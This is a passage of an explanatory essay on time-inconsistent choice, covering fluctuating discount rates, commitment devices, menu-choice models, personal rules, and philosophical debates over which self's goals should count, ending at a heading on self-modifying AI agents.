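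The risk of quitting also doesn't always decrease towards the end. *Time-inconsistent Planning* (2019) describes a student, Bob, who values passing a week-long course at 59 and could complete it for a total effort of 46 by working evenly. He has a fixed present bias that makes the current day's effort feel three times as large as it is. On the third day, he chooses what looks like the easiest path, which leaves an effort of 21 for the last day. On that day, the work feels like 63, more than the course is worth to him, so he quits. Because his present bias is fixed, he would do the same every time he took the course.

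## Preparing for one's own fluctuations: commitment and flexibility

A person who knows that her discount rate fluctuates can decide in advance which options to leave herself. She could arrange to receive 110 in a month, with no way to take 100 sooner, or keep both options open. If her rates have a mean of 5% a month and a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, she will take the 100 on 18% of the occasions when she is free to. Which arrangement is better depends on how we judge her choice on those occasions.

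If her rate on the day correctly measures how much she needs the money, she is right to take the 100 whenever she does, and the freedom to take it is worth about 0.49 per occasion on average, compared with having to wait. If a high rate is only a passing mood and her mean rate is the proper benchmark, the same freedom leaves her 0.85 worse off. Her rates have the same distribution in both cases and she behaves the same way on the day, so what she chooses beforehand is better evidence of which case applies.

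### When more options are better

Economists study such preparations as choices among menus. A person first chooses a menu and later picks one item from it. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, considers people who never prefer a smaller menu to a larger one that contains it. They may also prefer two menus combined to either one alone. Ahn and Sarver give the example of someone who can't tell whether she will want salad or steak for dinner, and so has a reason to keep both available. If she knew what she would want, she would gain nothing from combining the menus, because the best item would already be on one of them.

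Kreps's result is that we can describe such a person as if she were unsure of her future tastes:

U(A) = Σ p(s) · max over x in A of u(x, s).

Here A is the menu, s is a possible state of mind, p(s) is its probability and u(x, s) is how much she would enjoy item x in that state. She expects to pick the item that best suits her tastes when she chooses, and she does not object to those tastes.

However, her choices among menus don't fully reveal her beliefs, because a 10% chance of wanting steak badly adds as much to a menu's value as a 20% chance of wanting it half as badly.

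Higashi and colleagues avoid this problem by letting only the discount factor vary. In their model, every option gives her some consumption c now and a menu z for the next period, and the value of a menu is

U(A) = E[ max over (c, z) in A of (1 − δ)·u(c) + δ·U(z) ].

Each period, the decision maker draws a new discount factor δ from the same distribution, learns it, and then chooses. If δ never changed, this would be ordinary exponential discounting. Her choices among menus reveal the whole distribution of discount factors she expects, because the weights on the present and the future add up to one and her enjoyment of consumption doesn't depend on which δ she draws.

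When Higashi and colleagues apply the model to saving, the effect of more variation in a person's discount rate depends on how much she minds uneven consumption. More variation makes any given amount of future wealth more valuable to her, because she can spend it when she most wants to. If she doesn't much mind uneven consumption, she therefore saves a larger share of her wealth. If she minds it a lot, she saves less, since she can now get by on less. With logarithmic utility, the two effects cancel.

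A person of this kind never pays to remove an option. The model therefore excludes the sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, who sometimes would.

### When fewer options are better

Gul and Pesendorfer's *Temptation and Self-Control* (2001) describes a woman who in the morning wants a vegetarian lunch but knows that by lunchtime she will crave a hamburger. She can go to a vegetarian restaurant or to one that also serves hamburgers. At the second, she may still order the vegetarian dish, but she has to resist the hamburger. She therefore likes the vegetarian menu best, the mixed menu less, and a menu with only the hamburger least.

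Their formula for the value of a menu is

U(A) = max over x in A of [u(x) + v(x)] − max over y in A of v(y).

The function u gives her ranking when she can commit herself, and v measures temptation. At lunch she picks the item with the highest u + v, which is a compromise between the two. The cost of self-control is the difference in v between the most tempting item and the one she picks.

Suppose u is 10 for the vegetarian dish and 6 for the hamburger, and the hamburger is more tempting by 3. She orders the vegetarian dish, since 10 is more than 6 + 3, but resisting the hamburger subtracts 3 from the mixed menu's value, so the menu is worth only 7. If the hamburger is more tempting by 5, she orders it. The mixed menu is then worth 6, the same as a menu with only hamburgers.

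The main assumption behind the formula is Set Betweenness, which means that if she likes menu A at least as much as menu B, the combined menu is no better than A and no worse than B. Kreps's undecided diner violates this because she can prefer the combined menu to either one alone.

Gul and Pesendorfer acknowledge that random temptation can violate it too. In a concrete version of their example, a woman craves something sweet on half of all days and something salty on the other half. One shop sells fruit and crisps, and another sells boiled sweets and nuts. In either shop she buys something unhealthy half the time. If one shop sold all four and she preferred fruit to boiled sweets and nuts to crisps, she would always buy something healthy. So even a person who regards her moods purely as temptations can benefit from more options.

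In Strotz's account, the morning self and the lunchtime self want different things, so removing the hamburger helps the first and hurts the second. Gul and Pesendorfer's diner has a single, consistent set of preferences, and commitment unambiguously benefits her by removing the temptation. That conclusion depends on the model treating her craving as a burden rather than as a competing point of view.

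### Resisting at a cost or giving in at random

Someone who prefers a menu without hamburgers might be afraid she'll eat one, or she might expect to resist and dislike the effort. *Costly Self-Control and Random Self-Indulgence* (Dekel and Lipman, 2012) shows that we often can't tell which is true from her choices among menus.

They compare Gul and Pesendorfer's model with a random version of Strotz's, in which the later self has no self-control at all but her preferences are uncertain. If w is the preference she turns out to have, the value of a menu is

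V(A) = E[ u(the item in A that w ranks highest) ].

The fluctuating-rate model with a benchmark has this form, where u is the value of each option at her mean discount rate and w is its value at her rate on the day.

Dekel and Lipman prove that for every person with costly self-control, there is a person who gives in at random and ranks all menus in exactly the same way. To construct this second person, let her later preference be v + a·u, where a is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. A low a means a strong temptation. In the lunch example, her later self orders the hamburger if its advantage in temptation (3) is greater than a times its disadvantage in u (4), which happens when a is below 0.75. She therefore eats the hamburger 75% of the time, and the mixed menu is worth 0.25·10 + 0.75·6 = 7, as before.

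In intermediate cases, the temptation varies in strength and the person can resist it at a cost. All three people in the table would give up 3 to avoid the mixed menu.

| Person | Orders the hamburger | Average loss from hamburgers | Average cost of resisting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same temptation every day (3), with self-control | never | 0 | 3 |
| Temptation of 6 on half the days and 2 on the rest, with self-control | 50% | 2 | 1 |
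| Random temptation, no self-control | 75% | 3 | 0 |

We can tell them apart by watching what they order. We can also compare how much two people who order the hamburger equally often would give up to avoid the mixed menu. If both order it half the time, the one without self-control would give up only 2, while the one in the middle row would give up 3 because she also wants to avoid the effort of resisting. Dekel and Lipman prove more generally that when two people have the same commitment preferences and make the same choices from menus, the one whose self-control takes effort has the stronger desire for commitment.

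The equivalence also holds in the other direction if the intensity of temptation varies smoothly enough. A smoothly fluctuating discount rate meets this condition for choices between now and one later date. Our person who takes the 100 on 18% of occasions would therefore pay 0.85 to remove that option, and someone who always waits but finds it a strain might pay the same.

Dekel and Lipman also ask when one person wants to commit herself whenever another does. If the two have the same u, this happens when they face the same kinds of temptation but hers are more intense, in the sense of first-order stochastic dominance. If their discount rates are normally distributed with the same mean, a wider spread makes her temptations more intense. Her unusually impatient days become more impatient and her unusually patient days more patient, and both changes take her further from the benchmark.

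These comparisons assume that people correctly predict their own choices. Le Yaouanq uses Dekel and Lipman's model only to describe what a person expects of herself and treats her later choices as separate data. A person who gives in to temptation less often than her choice of menu implies may have costly self-control, and one who gives in more often may have been too optimistic.

### Allowing for an emergency

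Most people who want to restrain themselves also want some freedom, because they may later have good reasons to change their plans as well as bad ones.

By the benchmark, waiting for the 110 is worth 104.6 to our person. Suppose she can bind herself to wait, but there is a 5% chance of an emergency in which the 100 would be worth 130 to her now. If she binds herself, she loses 25.4 in an emergency, an expected loss of 1.27. In the other 95% of cases, the commitment saves her 0.85 on average, an expected gain of only 0.80, so she should refuse it.

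With a 2% chance of an emergency, the expected loss is 0.51 and the expected gain is 0.83, so she should accept. She should refuse if the chance is above about 3.2%. The table shows how this threshold depends on the spread of her discount rates.

| Standard deviation of her rate | Expected cost of lapses without an emergency | Commitment is worthwhile if the chance of an emergency is below |
|---|---|---|
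| 2 points | 0.05 | 0.2% |
| 5 points | 0.85 | 3.2% |
| 10 points | 1.51 | 5.6% |

A bad choice here harms her less than a fifth as much as an emergency does when she can't get at the money. Even a person who gives in on a third of occasions should therefore not bind herself if she has an emergency more often than about once every 18 months. Commitment is more attractive when a lapse is very harmful and good reasons for an exception are rare, as with a drug that could kill her.

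### Minimum savings

A person can give up some of her freedom to choose and keep the rest. In *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006) work out which options she should leave herself when she has to divide a sum between spending now and saving.

Before she divides her money between spending c and saving k, she values a division at θU(c) + W(k), where θ is a random shock with a mean of 1. A high θ means that she has a good reason to spend. When she makes the division, she maximises θU(c) + βW(k) instead, with β below 1. Nobody else can observe θ, so she can't sign a contract that releases money only when she has a good reason to spend it.

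Amador and colleagues find that the best arrangement includes a minimum level of savings. Suppose β is 0.8 and θ is never above 1.5. When θ is 1.3, she wants to spend as much as her earlier self would have wanted at a θ of 1.3/0.8, or about 1.63. A shock that large never occurs, so she is certainly trying to spend too much, and preventing it sacrifices no useful flexibility. The best minimum is somewhat stricter than this argument requires, because raising the minimum slightly further still adds more in restraint than it loses in flexibility.

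Suppose θ is equally likely to take any value between 0.5 and 1.5, utility is logarithmic, and there is no interest. Their formulas then give these minimums.

| β | Best minimum, as a share of the total | How often she would like to save less |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 42% | 27% |
| 0.8 | 44% | 50% |
| 0.7 | 46% | 69% |
| 0.5 | 50% | always |

The minimum rises with the strength of her present bias. At a β of 0.5, her wish to spend is such weak evidence of her real needs that she does best to fix her savings in advance.

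She could impose the minimum on herself by putting part of her wealth into an asset she can't sell early. Amador and colleagues also point out that most pension systems in effect impose a minimum.

A minimum savings level alone is the best rule only if the density of θ does not fall too steeply before the minimum starts to bind. If β is 0.8, the density can fall by up to about 6% for each 1% increase in θ. If it falls faster, she can do better by also ruling out a range of savings levels above the minimum. People who would have chosen a level in that range move to one end or the other, and if enough of them move towards saving more, they gain on average. Similar results hold when β and the cost of self-control also vary at random, which brings the model closer to a person with fluctuating discount rates.

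Amador and colleagues also considered "money burning", which means destroying some of the person's money to discourage a choice. They claimed it was unnecessary when only two shocks are possible. Ambrus and Egorov (2013), in *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"*, showed that this was wrong and that, even with a continuous range of shocks, the best arrangement may burn money when the person's need is greatest. The correction doesn't concern the result about when a minimum is the complete solution.

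The example of the 110 shows how burning money can help. Instead of binding herself completely, the person could agree to forfeit 6 whenever she takes the 100. She would then give in on fewer than 2% of ordinary occasions, and in an emergency she could still take the 100 and forfeit the 6. With a 5% chance of an emergency, the remaining lapses and the fees cost her about 0.55 on average, compared with 0.80 under complete freedom and 1.27 under complete commitment.

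She can do better still if she can prove that she has an emergency. Halac and Yared, in *Commitment vs Flexibility with Costly Verification*, show that when the cost of an audit is low enough, the best rule is a limit with an escape clause. The person may do as she likes up to the limit, and if it is too tight, she can ask for an audit and then do whatever her situation justifies. If an audit cost our person 5 in an emergency, her expected cost would fall to 0.25. When audits cost more, it may be better to audit only intermediate requests.

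Needs that last for several periods complicate the problem. Amador and colleagues showed in earlier work that the minimum-savings result extends to many periods if each period's shock is independent of the others. Halac and Yared study a present-biased government whose shocks persist.

### Personal rules

Many people resist temptation without a locked account or a fee. *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict "Eyes Open" Self-Control* (Ainslie, 2012) argues that they do this by treating each choice as a test case. If a dieter eats cake tonight, she has reason to expect she will eat it tomorrow too, so tonight's choice puts the whole diet at stake. Ainslie compares this to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which her successive selves cooperate as long as each expects the later ones to do the same.

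The mechanism depends on the shape of the hyperbolic curve. Suppose a hyperbolic discounter with α = 0.12 a month chooses at the start of every month between 100 now and 110 a month later. If she considers only today's choice, the 110 is worth 98.2 to her now, so she takes the 100. But if she believes that she will choose the same option six months in a row, waiting every time is worth 474.8 to her now and taking the 100 every time is worth 473.5, so she waits. If she considered only five months, she would still take the 100.

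Grouping choices in this way does not help an exponential discounter. If her rate today is 12% a month, the 110 is worth 97.6, and waiting looks worse by the same proportion in every later month's choice, so she is content for her later selves to give in too. A personal rule could help someone whose rate fluctuates only if her bad mood affected her current choice more than it affected her view of later ones.

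Ainslie prefers this account to theories in which people use a separate faculty of willpower or avoid looking at the temptation. With a personal rule, a person can pay full attention to the cake and still refuse it, because she most wants to refuse once she counts everything that depends on her choice. He concedes that researchers have studied the effect of grouping choices less than his other predictions. His theory also can't predict a unique choice from a person's incentives alone, since what she does also depends on what she expects of herself.

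An objection to personal rules is that they become rigid. If a lapse does harm because of what it implies about the future, then a justified exception can be harmful too, since the person may not be sure afterwards that it was justified. Suppose our original person, with her mean rate of 5%, has followed a rule of always waiting for the 110, and fears that a single exception would end the rule and return her to giving in on 18% of occasions. She would then lose 0.85 a month for ever, which is worth about 16.5 to her today. In an emergency that made the 100 worth 115 to her, she ought to take it, because waiting is worth only 104.6. She refuses, because the gain of about 10 is less than the 16.5 she thinks she would lose. She would take the 100 only if an emergency made it worth more than about 121 to her.

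She could write exceptions into the rule, but then she has to judge for herself whether each one applies, while she is tempted. Ainslie remarks that the craving often comes *after* a person has found a loophole. A rule against ever drinking leaves less room for loopholes than a rule against drinking too much, though it also forbids harmless drinks. Exceptions would be safer if they were judged by an outsider who doesn't share her craving.

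### Who uses commitment devices

Examples of voluntary commitment are easy to find. Ainslie cites research on people who buy tempting goods in small packages although larger ones are cheaper, and on people who set themselves deadlines for term papers and unpleasant medical tests. The economist Alfred Marshall noticed long before that poor people bought coal and alcohol in small amounts instead of keeping a cheaper stock at home, though they may also have lacked the cash for a larger purchase. In one experiment, animals pecked a key whose only effect was to prevent a later choice between a small immediate amount of food and a larger delayed one, so commitment doesn't seem to require much theorising about oneself.

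Most people decline a formal commitment device when offered one. Take-up was 35% and 11% in the two field studies mentioned earlier. Some of them may be right to decline. By the calculation above, a person who gives in on 18% of occasions should refuse to bind herself if the chance of an emergency is above 3.2%. Someone with little in the bank could easily face a higher risk. She may also have a pension that already locks away as much as she wants.

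Others probably underestimate how much they fluctuate, as people do when they predict their appetites in a calm moment. Suppose our person's rate has a standard deviation of 5 points but she thinks it is 3. She expects to give in on 7% of occasions when the true figure is 18%, and she refuses commitment if the chance of an emergency is above 1.2%. If the chance is 2%, refusing is a mistake. She could also overlook a possible state of mind, and Ahn and Sarver show how to detect this by comparing a person's choice of menus with her later choices.

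Taking up a commitment device doesn't prove that it helps. A fee for giving in helps a person whose discount rate varies moderately. But if she gives in because she enters a hot mode on 18% of occasions, she still gives in each time and also pays the fee. A fee of 5 would cost her 0.90 a month and prevent nothing, whereas removing the option would save her 0.85. If she signs up because she believes the fee will stop her, she ends up worse off than with no commitment.

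## When the goal itself changes

A commitment device holds a person to an earlier choice, which helps her only if the earlier choice was the better one. If only her patience varies, her mean discount rate can serve as a conventional benchmark for judging which choice is better. But people's goals also change, and then it is much less clear what benchmark to use.

Suppose a woman can have 100 in cash now or a place on a sailing course in a month, which will be worth 110 to her when it starts. At her usual discount rate of 5% a month, the course is worth about 104.6 today, so she plans to wait. When she has to choose, she takes the cash because the course is now worth only about 97.6 to her. Her discount rate may have risen to 12% for the day, or it may still be 5% but she now values the course itself 6.8% less because she has lost some interest in sailing.

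If she has lost interest, her break-even rate has fallen from 9.5% to about 2.5% a month, much as hunger lowers it by making a snack more valuable. To find out whether she has lost interest or is only impatient, an observer could offer her 100 in cash today or a course today that she used to value at 105. She takes the course if she is only impatient, but takes the cash if she has lost interest, because the course is then worth about 97.9 to her.

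Once her discount rate returns to 5%, the impatient woman wishes she had waited, while the woman who no longer cares for sailing has nothing to regret. In *Dangers of Willpower*, Ainslie draws a similar contrast among drug users. Conventional utility theory can explain a user who simply prefers drugs to sobriety, but not an addict who buys disulfiram, a medicine that will make her ill if she drinks, to limit her own future choices.

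### Armstrong's two rewards

Goals can also seem to change on a regular schedule. Stuart Armstrong (2017), in *Resolving human inconsistency in a simple model*, describes an agent with a long-term reward R_l and a short-term reward R_s, such as the pleasure of food or drugs. At each turn t, the agent maximises

R(t) = Σ [ γ_l^τ·R_l(t+τ) + γ_s^τ·R_s(t+τ) ],

where the sum runs over every delay τ from zero upwards. The two discount factors satisfy 0 < γ_s < γ_l ≤ 1, so the short-term reward fades faster with distance.

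At the next turn, the agent restarts the sum from τ = 0. This changes how much one reward counts against the other because there are two discount factors; restarting would make no difference if there were only one.

Suppose γ_l = 0.95 and γ_s = 0.6, and a party gives the agent 7 units of short-term reward but takes away 5 units of long-term reward on the same turn. Ten turns ahead, the gain is worth about 0.04 and the loss about 3, so the agent plans to stay home. One turn ahead, they are worth 4.2 and 4.75, so the agent still plans to stay home. On the night of the party, they are worth 7 and 5, so the agent goes.

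A person with a single exponential discount rate would never switch in this way, however much it fluctuated, because the pleasure and the cost arrive together. Armstrong's agent switches every time, even though its discount factors are fixed, because in effect it wants different things from a party tonight and a party next week.

Armstrong considers three ways to make the agent consistent.

**Freezing the present weighting** means that the agent keeps its current weights forever. A short-term reward t turns from now counts (γ_s/γ_l)^t as much as a long-term reward on the same turn, and its weight doesn't rise when that turn arrives. After ten turns the ratio is about 1%, so a party would have to give about 495 units of pleasure to make up for a long-term loss of 5. The agent has practically given up short-term rewards, except those it can enjoy in the next few turns.

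The agent can balance the two rewards by discounting both at the same rate. If both factors are 0.95, the weight on a party ten turns away rises about a hundredfold, from 0.006 to 0.6, and the agent plans its whole future around parties that it used to plan to avoid. Setting both factors at 0.6 gives the two rewards the same relative weight, but then the agent hardly cares about anything ten turns away.

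**The designer can fit a new reward to typical behaviour.** Armstrong imagines an agent with a story about what sort of person it is. If it regards short-term pleasures as sins, it may be happy to freeze its weights and lose those pleasures. If it regards them as quirks or indulgences, it may want to keep about as many as it has now, or slightly fewer. The designer therefore looks at what the agent does in ordinary circumstances and chooses a consistent reward that would lead to much the same life, but more efficiently. Armstrong notes that this is a problem in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour.

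A fitted reward could be more efficient. Suppose that parties offer anything from 0 to 10 units of pleasure with equal probability, and always reduce long-term reward by 5. Half the invitations arrive on the day, and the agent accepts those offering more than 5 units of pleasure. The other half require a binding answer ten turns ahead, and the agent refuses them all. It therefore attends a quarter of the parties, with an average pleasure of 7.5. A consistent agent that gave short-term reward two-thirds of the weight of long-term reward would accept any party offering more than 7.5, whenever the invitation came. It would also attend a quarter of the parties, but with an average pleasure of 8.75.

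The table shows how much a unit of short-term reward counts, compared with a unit of long-term reward on the same turn.

| Agent | When planning ten turns ahead | When the turn arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.01 | 1 |
| Frozen at the start | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Balanced | 1 | 1 |
| Fitted to typical behaviour | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The fitted weight depends heavily on what counts as typical. If every invitation had arrived on the day of the party, the agent would have gone to half the parties, and the fitted weight would be 1. How much it values pleasure for the rest of its life would then depend on when its friends happened to send invitations. The fit also treats past lapses as evidence of what the agent wants, which someone ashamed of them would reject. A commenter on *Resolving human inconsistency in a simple model* doubts that the two-reward formula describes human decisions accurately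 enough for people to use it to change what they value.

In another comment on Armstrong's post, Vanessa Kosoy objects that freezing is correct by definition. If an agent that follows R has to design its successor now, it should design one that also follows R, because R will usually rate that design highest. Armstrong's complaint that freezing destroys a source of reward would then not count against freezing, since the frozen reward assigns almost no value to what is lost.

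This is right if the agent's present reward is the proper standard, but that is what the two of them disagree about. The agent could use the same argument next week to freeze a different weighting, one that gives next week's party full value. Formal results on agents that can alter their own goals raise the same question of which reward to use when judging the change.

### Two test cases

In *Later selves and moral principles* (1973), the philosopher Derek Parfit suggests that different views of personal identity support different moral claims. His best-known illustration comes from his book *Reasons and Persons* (1984), and *Parfit and the Russians* (Beck, 1989) quotes it in full.

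Parfit imagines a young Russian in the nineteenth century who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a legal document that will give the land away automatically and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise not to revoke it, even if he asks her to. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should regard him as having ceased to exist. In middle age, he asks her to revoke the document. Parfit thinks she should refuse, because the man who could release her from the promise no longer exists.

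In the other case, only patience changes. A woman discounts at 8% a year when she is 30 and at 2% when she is 60. At 30, she can spend 10,000 or invest it at 4% until she is 60, when it will have grown to about 33,200. The amounts again stand for how much the money is worth to her. At 8%, the later sum is worth only about 3,000 to her, so she spends the 10,000. Looking back at 60 with her 2% rate, she judges that the investment was worth about 18,200 and thinks she was foolish.

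A mean rate is a reasonable benchmark when rates fluctuate around a steady level, but hers depends on how long she lives. If she spends half her adult life at each rate, the mean is 5%, and she was right to spend the money. But if she becomes patient at 40 and lives to 90, her mean from age 30 is 3%, and she was wrong to spend it.

### The present self decides

One view is that a person's reasons come from what she wants when she acts. Her past wants are over, and her future ones matter only as far as she cares about them now. Kosoy's objection relies on this premise. A rival theory is that a rational person should care equally about every part of her future, which implies that anyone who prefers a smaller pleasure because it comes sooner is irrational. Parfit uses that common preference to argue against the theory, though Adams (1989), in *Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?*, finds these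 arguments much less persuasive than Parfit's other objections to it.

On this view, no choice is bad if the person wholeheartedly prefers it at the time. The young Russian is right to sign the document, and the older one is right to ask his wife to revoke it. The woman is right to spend at 30 and has no grounds for blaming herself at 60. Someone who, on an impatient day, takes 100 now over 110 in a month has not made a mistake either. Self-control fails only when someone acts against her own judgment at that moment.

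A common complaint is that anyone whose preferences change can be exploited. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, gives the example of someone whose friend has spare tickets for two musicals. In the morning she prefers *Hamilton* and pays a little for that ticket, though she could have had *In the Heights* for free. In the afternoon she prefers *In the Heights* and pays again to switch. The result is the same whether her discounting or her taste in musicals changed.

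Pettigrew denies that this makes her irrational. She has no particular reason to expect this pair of offers, and no fixed preference would serve her better in every situation. If she had preferred *In the Heights* all day and had received only the morning offer, she would have made the choice that her actual morning self considers worse. This seems a good reply to the charge of irrationality, but it doesn't establish which ticket was better for her.

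### The earlier planning self decides

Another view is that the self who made the plan should have authority, because she chose calmly and in advance. Strotz's practical advice to trust people's judgment about distant dates fits this view. This view suits the dieter, whose plans are usually wiser than what she does when she sees the cake.

It also supports Parfit's conclusion that the Russian's wife should refuse. But Beck argues that Parfit applies his principles selectively. If the older man is a different self who can't release the wife from her promise, then the younger man can't bind him by a promise either. The older man will inherit the estates, so the younger man has tried to give away property that isn't his.

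The wife will have changed too, so if about twenty years have passed, her connection to the woman who made the promise is also weaker. The husband has lost his socialism but not all his memories, projects and character traits, so he presumably keeps some right to release her from the promise. Beck also points out that the document requires the consent of his *wife*, and if losing his ideals amounts to death, she is now his widow.

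Many readers probably side with the young man because they like what he wants to do. In the reverse case, a young miser foresees that he will become generous and signs a document to stop himself giving the land away. The view still implies that his wife should hold him to it, but I doubt many people would agree.

The woman whose patience grows with age raises the same difficulty without any politics. If her younger, less patient self has authority, she may spend the 10,000 and also borrow against her pension, and her more patient self at 60 has no say. People are often less patient when a temptation is near than they were when they planned for it, but over a lifetime the earlier self can be the less patient one.

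Deferring to the *later* self raises a different problem, because the choice itself may have produced her approval. Pettigrew discusses this in relation to nudges, which steer people without forbidding any option. If a nudge changes someone's values, she may approve of it afterwards only because of that change. Similarly, a person could be glad she started taking a drug only because taking it changed her values.

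### All selves count, with weights

Pettigrew compares a person to a company whose chief executive changes over time. The present self is in charge, but she makes decisions on behalf of all the selves. She should use her own beliefs about the facts, and value each option by a weighted average:

U(option) = Σ α_i·U_i(the life that results from it),

where U_i is how much the self at time i values that life, and the weights α_i add up to 1.

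In his main example, Aneri has to choose between becoming a police officer and a conservation officer. She now values police work at 3 and conservation at 5. If she joins the police, she will come to value conformity more and will then value police work at 10. If she goes into conservation, her values will stay the same. If she gives her present self a weight of α and her future self a weight of 1 − α, police work is worth 3α + 10(1 − α) and conservation is worth 5, so she should join the police if α is below 5/7.

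If people must weigh their past, present and future selves equally, they should sometimes adapt to injustice. Suppose all three of someone's selves would value a slightly reformed society at 3. Her past and present selves value the oppressive one at 2, but she could train herself to like it. With equal weights, she should do so if her future self would then value it at more than 5. Pettigrew finds this intolerable. He argues that she may give more weight to selves who share her memories, beliefs and values, and to past selves whose sacrifices benefited her.

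Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the young Russian values giving the land away at 10 and keeping it at 4, and that his older self will value these at 2 and 12. He should sign if his younger self has more than 62.5% of the weight. If his older self will value keeping the land at 40, the younger self needs more than 86%. It would be odd if becoming greedier gave the older man more influence. Pettigrew, discussing a man deciding whether to bind himself to donate part of his pension, answers that the older self's weight shrinks as his values move further from the younger self's. This works only if the weight shrinks fast enough to offset the stronger desire, which depends on the exact rule.

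Because the rule gives the present self extra weight, its answers also change over time. It may favour signing when the man is young and asking for revocation when he is older. Pettigrew accepts such changes. Fixed equal weights would avoid them, but a person would then have to care as much about a barely recognisable self fifty years away as about herself today. Pettigrew's rule may be acceptable as advice for someone making a decision, but it doesn't provide a single benchmark for judging her choices across her life.

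For the woman who becomes more patient, the answer depends on whether we express each self's valuation in money received at 30 or in money received at 60.

| Money received at | Age 30: spend or invest | Age 60: spend or invest | She should invest if her older self has more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10,000 or 3,000 | 10,000 or 18,200 | 46% of the weight |
| 60 | 110,200 or 33,200 | 18,200 or 33,200 | 84% of the weight |

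Each self ranks the options the same way in both rows. The second row multiplies the younger self's values by about 11 and the older self's by less than 2, so the younger self has more influence on the total.

### Only undistorted choices count

Bernheim and Rangel, whose hot mode appeared earlier, proposed a different approach in a 2009 article on welfare economics. They start with all of a person's choices, whatever her mood or the date, and discard those she made while misunderstanding her options, for example under the influence of a drug cue. They count one option as better for her than another if, in the remaining choices, she never picks the second when both are available. If she sometimes picks one and sometimes the other, they don't rank the two.

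This avoids having to decide which self is the real one, and it works well for an addict if we have independent evidence that cues distort her judgment. But an impatient mood is not obviously a misunderstanding, since the person in the running example knows what 110 is and when it will arrive. If we keep all her choices, we cannot rank the two rewards, because she takes the 100 on 18% of occasions. With normally distributed rates, however large a delayed reward is, there is some chance she would refuse it, so none would ever count as better than 100 now.

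The approach doesn't resolve the Russian's case, because he understands the consequences both when he signs the document and when he asks his wife to revoke it. It also doesn't rank the woman's two options at 30 and 60. To get an answer, we would have to call middle-aged conservatism or youthful impatience a distortion, which would restate the original disagreement.

### Hammond's potential addict

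In 1976, the economist Peter Hammond described a potential addict who is considering whether to try a drug. She would most like to take it for a while and then stop. Her second choice is never to start, and her last is to become addicted. But once she has started, she will want to continue. The numbers below are illustrative, and only their order within each column matters.

| Outcome | Value before she starts | Value after she has started |
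|---|---|---|
| Takes the drug for a while, then stops | 10 | 5 |
| Never starts | 6 | 2 |
| Continues and becomes addicted | 0 | 8 |

A naive person starts, intending to stop, and becomes addicted, while a sophisticated person predicts that she would become addicted and never starts. She avoids the worst outcome but gives up the best one, because she treats her later behaviour as something she can change only by external means.

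The philosopher Edward McClennen argued for a third possibility, which he called resolute choice. The resolute person starts taking the drug and then stops because that was her plan, although she would now prefer to continue. She does this without a commitment device, such as removing the drug or attaching a penalty to using it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007), McClennen and David Gauthier hold that a rational person follows the way of deliberating that best serves her concerns overall, which sometimes requires an action that would not be best if considered separately.

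In the table, resolute choice scores higher than sophisticated choice on both sets of values (10 versus 6, and 5 versus 2). The later self would still rather continue, but she can see that a person known to give in would never have started.

The same reasoning has an awkward consequence in Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A billionaire will pay a million dollars to anyone who, at midnight, sincerely intends to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin would make her ill for a day, and the money arrives before the afternoon. A resolute person can form the intention and get the money, but she must then drink the toxin for no further benefit. Gauthier and McClennen accept that she should drink it. Others think any theory with this result must be wrong.

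Michael Bratman gives plans a more limited authority. He thinks a rational planner should normally keep to a plan unless something is wrong with it, and should consider how she will see things when it is complete. This gives the person waiting for the 110 a reason to keep waiting, because she will usually be glad at the end of the month that she did. The Russian expects to regret his plan once the land is gone, so Bratman's view gives him no reason to keep it.

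Defenders of resolute choice mainly have in mind people who keep some large concern throughout their lives but serve it badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that inconsistency may be inevitable for someone too fragmented to keep any such concern. Resolution therefore makes most sense when only patience fluctuates. Even then, showing that holding out would be rational doesn't show that a person can do it. Someone who could always be resolute would wait for the 110 every time, whatever her discount rate that day.

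### Why there may be no average goal

A foresighted person could put probabilities on her future goals, as she does on her future discount rates. But goals are harder to average because they have no common unit, while discount rates are all measured in percent per month.

Suppose a woman is buying herself a present that she will use for years. There is a 60% chance that she will want to sail and a 40% chance that she will want to play the piano. If each possible future self values the thing she wants at 10 and the other at nothing, a boat has an expected value of 6 and a piano 4. Doubling all the values of the piano-playing self leaves that self's preferences unchanged, including her preferences between gambles, but it raises the piano's expected value to 8, so the woman should buy the piano instead. The best purchase therefore depends on how the two selves' values are scaled, which their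 preferences don't determine. Kreps's model of flexibility had the same problem.

One remedy is to give each self's worst outcome a value of 0 and her best a value of 1. Pettigrew objects that a man could then make a lemon ice cream more valuable to himself just by imagining worse tortures. Looking for outcomes that both selves value equally doesn't work well either. Aneri may say that she likes chocolate ice cream as much as she did before she joined the police, but eating it is now part of a life she values differently.

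The selves' values need a common zero as well as common units, because a person's choice can affect which later self will exist. If Aneri gives equal weight to her present and future selves, police work is worth 6.5 and conservation 5. Subtracting 6 from every value her police self assigns leaves the differences between those values unchanged, but it lowers police work to 3.5, below conservation.

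Pettigrew's own solution is to compare changes in preference. Aneri might judge that her liking for one complete life has grown by as much as she used to prefer a second life to a third. Two suitable judgments of this kind fix both the unit and the zero, and he thinks it is reasonable to ask people to make them. The philosopher L. A. Paul is more sceptical about how well we can understand the selves we will become after an experience such as parenthood. The Amsterdam office workers, whose hunger affected the snacks they chose for the following week, give some reason to share her doubts. People who misjudge how much they will want a chocolate bar in a week may also misjudge how much they will love a child or a career in twenty years.

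We can still predict what a person will do. The probability that the woman abandons her plan to sail is the sum of the probabilities of the goals that would lead her to choose something else. But we need a common scale to say whether she would lose anything by abandoning it, and how much.

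## Whether a self-modifying agent would keep its goals stable

People can't change their discount rate just by deciding to, but a computer program that can edit its own code might be able to. It wouldn't need a locked account to bind its later self, because it could write the later self's code. Self-modification here means any change an agent makes to its own decision rule, discount rate or goals. Most research on how an agent would use this ability comes from the field of artificial intelligence.

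### Omohundro's argument

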